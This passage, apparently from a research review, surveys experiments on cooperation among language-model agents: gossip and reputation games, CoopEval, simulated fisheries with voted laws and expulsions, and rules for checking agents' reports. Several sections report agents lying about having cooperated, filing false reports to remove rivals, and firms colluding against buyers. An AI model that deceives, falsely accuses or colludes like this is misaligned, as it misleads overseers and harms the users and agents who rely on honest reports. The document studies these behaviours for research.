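The game had nine agents and 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so each agent made only four donation decisions. This is a much shorter test of individual conduct than "36 rounds" suggests.

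If agents know which round is the last, selfish agents should never give, by the same backward induction as in the public goods game. An indefinite horizon changes this. Suppose donors stop giving as soon as anyone is seen to defect, and that each agent alternates between giving and receiving. Let c be the cost of a gift, b its value to the recipient and γ the weight an agent puts on its next payoff relative to its current one. Continuing to give is then worth

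−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

while defecting brings nothing from then on. Giving therefore pays when γ is above c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. The prompts set it at 0.99.

The corresponding proof for gossip has a gap. It assumes that donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for defecting and that recipients report every refusal, so a donor that refuses a defector also gets a bad reputation, as under image scoring. The donor would do better to pay 1 token and keep its good reputation, so the threat of refusal is not credible.

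Donors can avoid this problem by ignoring complaints from agents who already have a bad reputation. Messages in ordinary language may make this easier because they give context. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a signal of 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless agents were told what the digits meant. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages.

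### Results by model

The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. In the main runs, the prompts included advice on how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by departing from it. The last column comes from runs without this advice.

| Model | Known last round, gossip | No fixed end, no gossip | No fixed end, gossip | No fixed end, gossip, no advice |
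|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0% | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 36% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 0% | 94% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 8% | 60% | 91% |

Gossip increased giving in every model when the prompt specified no last round. When it specified one, only GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick gave much. Play always stopped after 36 rounds, so this difference came from the prompt, not from how long the agents played.

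The advice about equilibria was not essential, since average giving across the eight models was 86 percent with it and 83 percent without. Even without it, however, agents did not have to discover the value of a good reputation by themselves, because the rules stated that everyone could read the messages and might act on them.

The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini combine very different runs. Their standard errors in the main runs exceed 20 percentage points, so some runs probably ended close to full cooperation and others close to none. Results also varied between games. Llama's cooperation with gossip fell from 94 percent to 17 percent when both agents in a pair chose simultaneously whether to help each other.

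Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, whereas chat models often cooperate when it is unprofitable. GPT-4o mini fits this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved almost identically with its thinking mode on and off. The modes differed more clearly when the researchers lowered γ to 0.1, where giving is unprofitable. The thinking version never gave, while the non-thinking version gave 27 percent of the time. At a γ of 0.5, the thinking version gave 80 percent of the time, and one of its agents correctly estimated the value of continuing to cooperate at about 2 tokens.

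Gossip also worked as a penalty in a simulated market, where six buyers could review sellers, switch to another seller or buy nothing. The share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 percent with the thinking version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4o mini, it rose only from 0 to 13 percent, and average earnings did not improve.

### CoopEval: four mechanisms on the same models

Reputation is hard to compare with other sanctions across these studies because the games, models and prompts differ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four mechanisms on the same six model configurations, four of them from late 2025. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own points.

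Under repetition, the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change at random each round, and players see a record of each new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved towards others. The prompts for repetition and reputation give an 80 percent chance of another round.

A mediator is a program that players can let decide for them, knowing in advance what it will do. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and defect for those who delegated if anyone does not. This lets players refuse to cooperate with defectors in the same round, before anyone can exploit a cooperator.

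A contract is an agreement between players to pay each other amounts that depend on what each of them does. In both the mediator and contract games, each agent proposes a mediator or contract, the group votes on the proposals, and agents then decide whether to use the winning one.

The main results are average payoffs, not cooperation rates. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. Each model played in every possible combination with the others, and the scores are averages over the four games.

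| Mechanism | All six | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
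| Contract | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

Contracts ranked first and reputation last. The two reputation scores have margins of error of 10 and 14 points, so the fuller record may not be worse than the shorter one, but it did not bring the benefit that theory suggests.

Tewolde and colleagues rank the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash best overall, but the two earned the least under reputation. Unlike the other agents, they did not defect heavily in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so the others may have exploited them.

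The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. Mediators, contracts and repetition then all reached scores of at least 99, as GPT-4o and other weak performers lost users. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 2. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because partners change every round, so reputation might also score higher in a population without weak players.

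### Defection with and without reasoning

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected in nearly every one-shot game. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20 percent of the time. This complicates Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' claim about reasoning models, because recent models defect with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash is the best test because it played in both modes, and the version without reasoning returned its decisions with no explanation.

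Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points in games where defection does that. The second study therefore shows that recent models follow a selfish instruction in both modes, but it does not show that they would be equally selfish without one. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was also hardly generous, since it sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

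### A penalty agreed in advance

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff from cooperating | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Own payoff from defecting | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

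Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. The payment works like a fine, and any amount above 1 point would be enough. Unlike a punishment point, it transfers points to the victim instead of destroying them. Nobody has to decide whether to punish after the offence, so the threat is credible even in a single round and second-order free riding disappears. But the players must agree to the payment beforehand, and something outside the game must enforce it. In *CoopEval*, the software enforced it automatically and at no cost.

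The models were fairly good at writing such contracts. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposals ensured that cooperating was never worse than defecting and sometimes better, compared with 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and only Claude exceeded 67 percent. Because the group voted on the proposals, one good contract was often enough.

Contracts do not guarantee a fair division of payoffs, though. Claude earned 56 on the scale, while Gemini without reasoning earned 114, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated without payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

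### Why an accurate record was not enough

The records in *CoopEval* were accurate, so false gossip cannot explain why reputation did so badly. Agents punished defection by defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so an agent had little reason to earn a good record.

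Agents also could not choose their partners. In a three-player public goods game, an agent that withholds its contribution from a defector withholds it from the third player as well, who may have done nothing wrong. RepuNet's agents could drop a defector and keep cooperating with others.

Gossip may work better than a bare record because agents can learn from it what the community approves of, but comparing ALIGN with *CoopEval* cannot show this. ALIGN's agents played with copies of the same model, while those in *CoopEval* met a mixture. The payoffs also differed. A gift in ALIGN gave the recipient five times what the giver gave up, whereas an agent that cooperated in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma gave up 1 point and its partner gained 2. A fair test would give the same mixed population accurate records in some runs and gossip in others.

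### False gossip and lasting mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lying by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two liars. Although an agent cannot check a report about a stranger, it can recognise a false message about its own conduct and discount later messages from the same source. In another test, donors could describe their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly remained honest and cooperative, while some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated.

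Some ordinary agents sent false messages without being instructed to lie. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. A Qwen3-235B agent received a gift but condemned the donor for defecting and advised others to refuse to cooperate with it. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain, so these messages look more like errors than deception.

Such errors can do lasting harm when the log is permanent. Suppose recipients wrongly report 5 percent of gifts as refusals, and donors never forgive a bad report. An agent that always gives would then have a 19 percent chance of getting a bad reputation over its four donations, and 84 percent of fully cooperative runs would contain at least one false accusation. The accused agent cannot put things right with its accuser because the two never meet again. The high cooperation rates suggest that most models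 made fewer errors than this or that their agents were more forgiving.

RepuNet's reputations are easier to repair because agents revise them after each encounter. But agents gossip to one listener at a time, so their opinions can diverge. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites theoretical work in which such disagreement undermines cooperation and gossip helps resolve the disagreement. Its own experiments use reinforcement-learning agents, so they do not show how language models would handle conflicting reports.

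### Defectors who move on

A defector can also avoid the effects of a bad reputation by finding partners who don't know about it. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 5 points for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, so a defector that met a new cooperator every round would earn more than an honest agent. With 19 other agents, this could last at most 19 rounds. In a large population it might last indefinitely, unless warnings reached new partners before the defector did.

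ALIGN's public log prevents this because every agent can read every warning. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others cooperated with it less and less as reports accumulated. But they had only nine agents to keep track of, and the defector could not change its name. Agents in RepuNet and *CoopEval* could not discard their records either, although opening a new account is easy on many online platforms. The models in *CoopEval* would have been especially vulnerable to defectors who discarded their records, since the models treated partners without a record better than partners who had just cooperated.

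Longer records do not always help. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the record from two to four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with shorter records. They suggest that models may handle long histories poorly. Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which cooperated less when they could see only the latest donation. Reputation in *CoopEval* also worked better when another round was less likely, although a good reputation is then worth less. The models may therefore have been reacting more to the amount or wording of the information than to the value of a good reputation.

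## Rules and penalties set by vote in a shared fishery

With reputation and gossip, each agent decides for itself whom to refuse. A group can also agree on one rule for everyone and a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulated fisheries, where free riding means taking too much from a common stock rather than contributing too little to a common pot. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for later rounds, whereas each round of a public goods game starts with fresh tokens. A few rounds of overfishing can therefore end the game for everyone, including the agents who limited their catch.

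### How a fish stock regrows

Fisheries models often use logistic regrowth. If S fish are left after the harvest, the next round starts with

S + rS(1 − S/K)

fish, where K is the largest stock the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed and again when the lake is nearly full. It peaks at half of K.

Suppose ten agents share a lake with K = 300 and r = 0.6. If they leave 150 fish, the stock grows by 0.6 × 150 × 0.5 = 45, to 195. They can then take 4.5 fish each, returning the stock to 150, and repeat this forever. If they instead take 6 each, a third more, the stock after each harvest falls to 135, 120, 103, 83, 59 and 28. In the seventh round the lake holds 43 fish, fewer than the 60 the agents want. The decline speeds up because the stock grows less as it shrinks, by 45 fish at first and 15 at the end.

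With r = 0.2, the most the lake can grow in a round is 15 fish, or 1.5 per agent.

### GovSim, without costly sanctions

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Its agents share a resource and can discuss how to use it, but they can't give up part of their own payoff to punish one another. Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best model had a survival rate below 54 percent. Communication between the agents was critical to sustaining the resource.

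van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results, including the advantage of larger models. They also found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found reasoning models less cooperative in the public goods game. The incentives may explain the difference. In a single round of the public goods game, an agent always earns more by withholding than by contributing. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces its own later catches, so even a selfish agent that works through the consequences has some reason for restraint.

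### Villagers who vote on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, added punishment and voting to a lake with logistic regrowth. Ten agents play villagers who must eat a fixed amount of fish each round. In every round, an agent

- chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and catches fish in proportion to its effort and the stock,
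- may punish one other villager by reducing that villager's savings,
- sees how hard others fished and what they have earned, and rewrites its personal strategy,
- proposes a policy for the community and votes on everyone's proposals.

The winning policy then appears word for word in every agent's prompt. The vote sets only the norm, and each agent judges for itself whether anyone has broken it and whether to punish them.

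The prompts don't explain how the stock regrows, so agents have to work this out from results. Because catches are proportional to the stock, its survival depends on the share agents take. A very small stock grows by a factor of nearly 1 + r per round, so it dies out if agents keep taking more than r/(1 + r) of it. That limit is 37.5 percent in the rich lake, where r is 0.6, and 16.7 percent in the harsh one, where r is 0.2.

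Each agent started with a one-sentence strategy, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do"). Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. Gupta and colleagues ran ten trials per condition, each lasting up to 50 rounds. A trial ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first villager starved, so both greed and excessive caution shorten survival time.

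They plotted survival times without listing the values, but their descriptions give the main pattern.

| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | Often reached round 50, especially from selfish starts |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | About 30 rounds from any start |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B | Collapsed early from any start | Often lasted longer from selfish starts |

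Altruistic groups of the smaller models sometimes caught so little in the rich lake that an agent starved. Mixed groups had no consistent advantage, although they did best in the rich lake when Gupta and colleagues used simple programmed agents.

DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model in the rich lake. In the conference version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues also place GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B in a separate group, apparently the shortest-lived. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time and the starting group for 2 percent. In the harsh lake, the model accounted for 6 percent of the variation, and which starting group helped depended on the model.

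The agents' proposed policies may explain why DeepSeek-R1 did better. In the printed examples, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o begin with an effort of 1.0. DeepSeek-R1's target falls to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's is still 0.9 in that round and reaches 0.6 only around round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but in the examples they seem to fall too slowly rather than stay the same.

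### What voting and punishment added

Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without voting, without learning from peers, and without either. The table gives the average number of rounds survived across both lakes and all starting groups. Gupta and colleagues don't report this average for the full system, but it can be calculated from the overall average of 20.98 if all four versions had the same number of runs, as their statistical tests imply.

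| | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Without learning from peers | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| With learning from peers | 17.6 | About 23.0 |

Voting helped groups last about 11 rounds longer when agents could not learn from one another and about 5 rounds longer when they could. With voting alone, groups that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds on average. Learning from peers helped very little, and it seems to have harmed groups that voted. An agent that copies the highest earner may be copying whoever is overfishing most.

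Not every model benefited. GPT-4o survived only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two. It is also unclear whether voting itself matters or whether any shared target would work as well. Testing a policy written by the researchers would have addressed this. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit numerical guidance worked better in GovSim than abstract ethical prompts, which suggests that how good the number is may matter more than who chose it.

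The long runs can't show whether punishment sustained cooperation over 50 rounds. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for the programmed agents, whose stock then declined faster. They did not repeat this with language models, and did not report how often the models punished or whom they punished.

The published settings put the cost of punishing at 0, although the description of the game requires a positive cost. If the runs with language models used that setting, punishers gave up nothing, so there was no second-order free riding to overcome. The penalty is 10 fish. With equal shares of the largest sustainable catch, a villager would need more than two rounds to catch that many in the rich lake and nearly seven in the harsh lake. A villager whose savings fall below zero dies, which ends the run, so punishing an overfisher could shorten a group's survival time even if it protected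 the fish.

A deduction from savings also does not restock the lake. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tests a penalty that puts the fish back. In its fishery, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. When a majority could vote to return the offender's catch to the lake, outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Some of that gain does not depend on deterrence. In the rich lake described above, putting 20 fish back when 60 remain leaves about 26 more in the next round, whether or not the offender changes its behaviour.

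### Laws written as programs

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, also let agents write the penalties. Its simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five agents running on the same model and lasts up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. An agent is permanently removed if its catch and savings can't cover the 7 fish it needs each round.

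After the harvest, the agents talk, and each can propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can change catch limits, move savings between agents and a common treasury, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, or remove agents from the game. By default, an agent that exceeds its limit loses the excess, so an agent with a limit of 7 fish that catches 10 loses 3.

Before a vote, the software runs each proposed law on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create fish from nothing or set a limit so low that an agent would starve, and a rejected law's author gets two chances to fix it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

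In one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run, for example, the lake could hold only 56 fish by round 5, and an agent named Luke proposed an emergency population cap. Whenever the stock fell below 28, his program would calculate how many agents to keep, which at that capacity was always one. The test run removed Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke himself, and the ballot listed all four names. The law passed 3 to 2 with votes from three of those four, so John, the only agent it spared, must have voted against it.

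The law's description specified a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order in the software's list determined who stayed. The lake's fish stock lasted until round 12, and no agents starved.

This run counts as the survival of an intact community under Rehm's main measure, which requires only that the game reach round 12 without anyone starving. Agents expelled by law do not count as losses.

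### What self-government achieved under abundance

Rehm tested eight models in three environments, with five runs per model. In the control runs, agents could talk but not make laws.

| Environment | Final capacity | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
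| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance amounts to nine more successful runs out of 40. It was statistically significant before correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211), and it varied widely between models.

| Model | Successful runs without laws | Successful runs with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
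| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Discussion alone cannot explain the gain, because the control groups also held discussions. Expulsion cannot explain it either, because only three of the 226 laws that agents passed under abundance allowed anyone to be expelled, while 160 were catch limits and 57 were welfare measures.

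Catch limits are therefore the most likely cause, but they combine a number agreed by the group with a penalty enforced by the software, which takes away any catch above the limit. Writing and testing a law also makes agents work through the lake's arithmetic, which might help even if nobody enforced the result. Rehm did not test advisory laws or limits imposed without a vote, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed.

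### Why the advantage vanished

Catch limits cannot solve fatal scarcity. The checker rejects any limit that would leave an agent with fewer than 7 fish, counting its savings, so five agents without savings can still take 35 fish when the lake replaces only 28. Welfare measures only move fish between agents, so at least one agent has to leave or starve unless the group has saved enough beforehand.

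The number of agents that must leave depends on when the group acts. If n agents take 7 fish each from a stock of S, the next round starts with 2(S − 7n) fish, up to capacity, so the stock holds steady only if S is at least 14n. A full lake of 56 can therefore feed four agents indefinitely, a stock of 42 can feed three, and anything from 14 to just under 28 can feed one. Luke's law is less extreme than it looks because, by the time it applied, the lake could not support a second agent without savings.

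This fits Rehm's results on timing. All seven groups that first removed someone in rounds 0 to 2 avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. The samples are small, and Rehm points out that the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

Most groups did not expel anyone in time. Under fatal scarcity, agents proposed 118 laws whose previews named the agents to be removed, and passed two. Most of the 118 would have removed at least two agents. Agents facing removal voted for these laws only 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted for them only 18 percent of the time.

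Rehm concludes that the main obstacle was passing laws, not drafting them. That is true of some models, such as Qwen 3.5 122B, which proposed 50 expulsion laws under fatal scarcity and passed none, but neither GPT-5.4 model proposed any expulsion laws. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law took effect, yet only six of 40 runs avoided starvation, four of them with Qwen 3.5 122B. Rehm notes that these lone agents also enacted slightly fewer laws than the groups that voted.

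### Expulsion now or later

Some expulsion laws apply only if the stock falls below a certain level. If the stock stays above that level during the test run, the list of effects includes no expulsions. Agents passed such laws more often, so Rehm tested the difference with a law that agents had passed. Its program removed any agent whose catch and savings totaled less than 7 fish. Rehm changed one number to make the removal happen either at once or only in a later crisis.

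Across 2,382 votes, agents approved the law 8.3 percent of the time when it removed a named agent immediately and 54.7 percent of the time when it deferred the removal. A follow-up varied the name and the timing separately.

| | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred removal | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Two thirds of the written reasons for votes on the deferred law mentioned the removal, so most voters had noticed it. Rehm takes this as evidence that how a choice is presented matters more than agents' ethical beliefs. However, the deferred law is also milder. It removes someone only if the stock falls to 10 fish or fewer, which may never happen, so a voter can reasonably accept it while rejecting immediate expulsion.

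In another test, agents voted on a law that would immediately remove one named agent. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. The rate rose to 91 percent when the prompt praised sacrifice for the community, and fell to 2.5 percent when it instructed agents to put their own survival first. The prompt praising sacrifice also endorsed removal and promised a reward for sacrifice, so it did more than change the agents' priorities.

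Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points with the added statement that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law met none of these conditions. Approval fell by only 10 points with the added statement that the removed agent would not survive.

Few of the expulsions in the live games were penalties for misconduct. The published laws mostly removed players based on their time in the game, their position in a list or their lack of fish. The law in the voting experiment removed whoever had too few fish, which is close to the opposite of punishing overfishing.

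### Who was left when the lake survived

Rehm also found that, under fatal scarcity, either giving agents extended reasoning or starting the treasury with 100 fish helped more than removing the vote. Each row of the table covers 40 runs, which began with 200 agents in total.

| Condition | Runs without starvation | Expulsion laws passed | Agents alive in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | None possible | 18 |
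| Majority vote | 1 | 5 of 147 | 18 |
| One agent decides | 6 | 32 of 32 | 19 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 11 | 47 of 156 | 33 |
| Majority vote, treasury of 100 fish | 11 | 5 of 49 | 56 |

(The last column follows from Rehm's averages and leaves out runs that ended early.)

All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expulsion. More agents survived to the end than in runs without laws, so these groups did not preserve the lake purely by sacrificing members. But the 15 runs that reached round 12 had only 2.2 agents left on average, although a full lake could have fed four.

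The treasury saved more agents with hardly any expulsions, and ten of its runs kept all five. It should have saved far more, because at the lowest capacity a full lake falls 7 fish short of the group's needs each round, and 100 fish would cover that shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. In 29 of the 40 runs, the agents failed to limit their catches and share out the reserve well enough to prevent starvation. Under duress, where careful saving could have kept everyone alive without expelling anyone, 38 of 40 groups failed with laws and 38 failed without them. Reluctance to expel members explains only part of the failure, since most groups also planned badly when nobody had to leave.

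## Reporting, fines and removal by an institution

In Rehm's fishery, agents voted on rules that software then enforced. *Internal vs. External* (2026) found that agents deliberating on their own rules were reluctant to legislate sanctions, whereas an external optimiser converged on them. In two other studies from 2026, the researchers wrote the rules and a program applied the penalties. Punishing did not reduce an agent's own payoff, so second-order free riding was less of a problem. But an agent that can trigger a heavy penalty without any loss to itself may also use it against innocent rivals.

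### Competitors who can report one another

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had agents compete for 15 rounds in three environments. In one, 16 to 64 marketing agents advertised products, and 64 simulated users each voted for a favourite post or abstained. In another, chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer that simulated users preferred. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a shared lake. The prompts listed the norms, such as no deceptive advertising or no overfishing.

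In each round, agents could report others, giving a written reason. The penalty was removal, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. The remaining agents could see which agents had been removed, but not who had reported them.

Ye and Steinhardt set up half the agents in each run to misbehave. In some runs, they trained Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. In others, they used prompts, with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to eliminating rivals with false reports. The other half had harmless training data or a friendly prompt.

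### Removing a rival for free

The simplest rule removes every reported agent immediately. With 16 marketing agents and 64 votes, each agent gets four votes on average. If eight agents are removed, the average rises to eight. Agents lose nothing by reporting others and nobody checks the reports, so a selfish agent should report every other agent.

The agents trained on bad data had no training in how to use reports, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they filed mostly false ones. One marketing agent reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. The same happened with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

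In the fishery, the same kind of agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those who overfish. However, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were removed within three rounds.

Honest agents sometimes reported too little, even though reporting was free. In pilot runs of the chatbot environment, agents rarely considered reporting an opponent, even for obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to the prompt.

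### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt tested four other rules, all of which use a small language model to check reports.

- Checked removes an agent only if the checker confirms the violation.
- Backfire also removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score. When agents report someone, their scores add up, and the checker examines the case once the total reaches two thirds, which is the score every agent starts with.
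- EscRepVote works like RepVote but penalises each further false report more heavily.

An agent with v confirmed reports has a reliability score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + F)

where F is the penalty for false reports. In RepVote, F is simply their number. In EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to F, the second adds 6, the third adds 9, and so on. The table shows the score of an agent with no confirmed reports, and how many it would need to return to two thirds.

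| False reports | RepVote score | Confirmed reports needed | EscRepVote score | Confirmed reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can keep its influence indefinitely by filing two accurate reports for every false one. Under EscRepVote, it cannot keep its influence this way. Neither rule removes an agent for a false report, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses influence but stays in the game.

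### How well the rules picked out violators

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each rule had removed as the rounds went by. A score of 1 means a rule did no better than random removal, and a score of 2 means roughly that it removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents. The table gives averages over eight runs per setting with Qwen3-Next-80B.

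| Rule | Marketing, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishery, bad training | Marketing, win-at-all-costs prompt | Chatbots, win-at-all-costs prompt | Fishery, win-at-all-costs prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 3.38 | 5.07 | 1.24 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
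| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |

When prompts told agents to file false reports, the simplest rule did worse than chance in all three environments. Backfire did best with these prompts, scoring 6.83 with chatbots, because it soon removes agents that lie constantly. But it scored only 0.72 with badly trained chatbots, because it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate report the checker rejects.

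EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In Ye and Steinhardt's main comparison, it removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest rule while removing the same share of violators. Small differences between scores mean little, because EscRepVote's score for badly trained marketing agents changed from 2.76 to 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt reran it with four runs per setting.

The scores also depend on which agents count as violators. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to label the agents, then checked a large sample with the stronger GPT-5.4. It found at least one violation by 38 percent of marketing agents, 62 percent of chatbots and 70 percent of fishers. Since only half the fishers had been set up to misbehave, many of the others must have broken a norm. GPT-5.4 also found violations by 37 percent of the fishers that GPT-5 mini had cleared, so some removals counted as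 wrongful were probably deserved.

None of these scores measures deterrence. A rule can score well by removing violators without making any of the remaining agents behave better.

### A market in which cooperation is the offence

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used penalties to stop agents from cooperating. The agents ran two firms that sold the same two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each unit of product A cost the first firm 40 dollars and the second 50, while each unit of product B cost the first firm 50 dollars and the second 40. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q was the number of units of that product on sale.

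The firms can compete in both products, or each can take the product it makes more cheaply and leave the other to its rival. The published costs and prices imply these results per round:

| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | $63.3 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The sellers face a social dilemma. If they have divided the market, a firm can gain 200 dollars by selling 20 units of its rival's product, which costs the rival 600 dollars. If both compete fully, both earn less than they would by keeping the market divided. Dividing the market is therefore cooperation between the firms at the expense of buyers. As Boyd and Richerson argued, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, and here it supports the norm that sellers should compete.

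### From warning to suspension and back

The rules were set out in a public governance graph, which listed the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one product. It first issued a warning without a fine. If the signs persisted, it fined the firm 35 percent of its profit for the round, then 75 percent, then 100 percent, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The last step was to suspend the firm, for example for five rounds.

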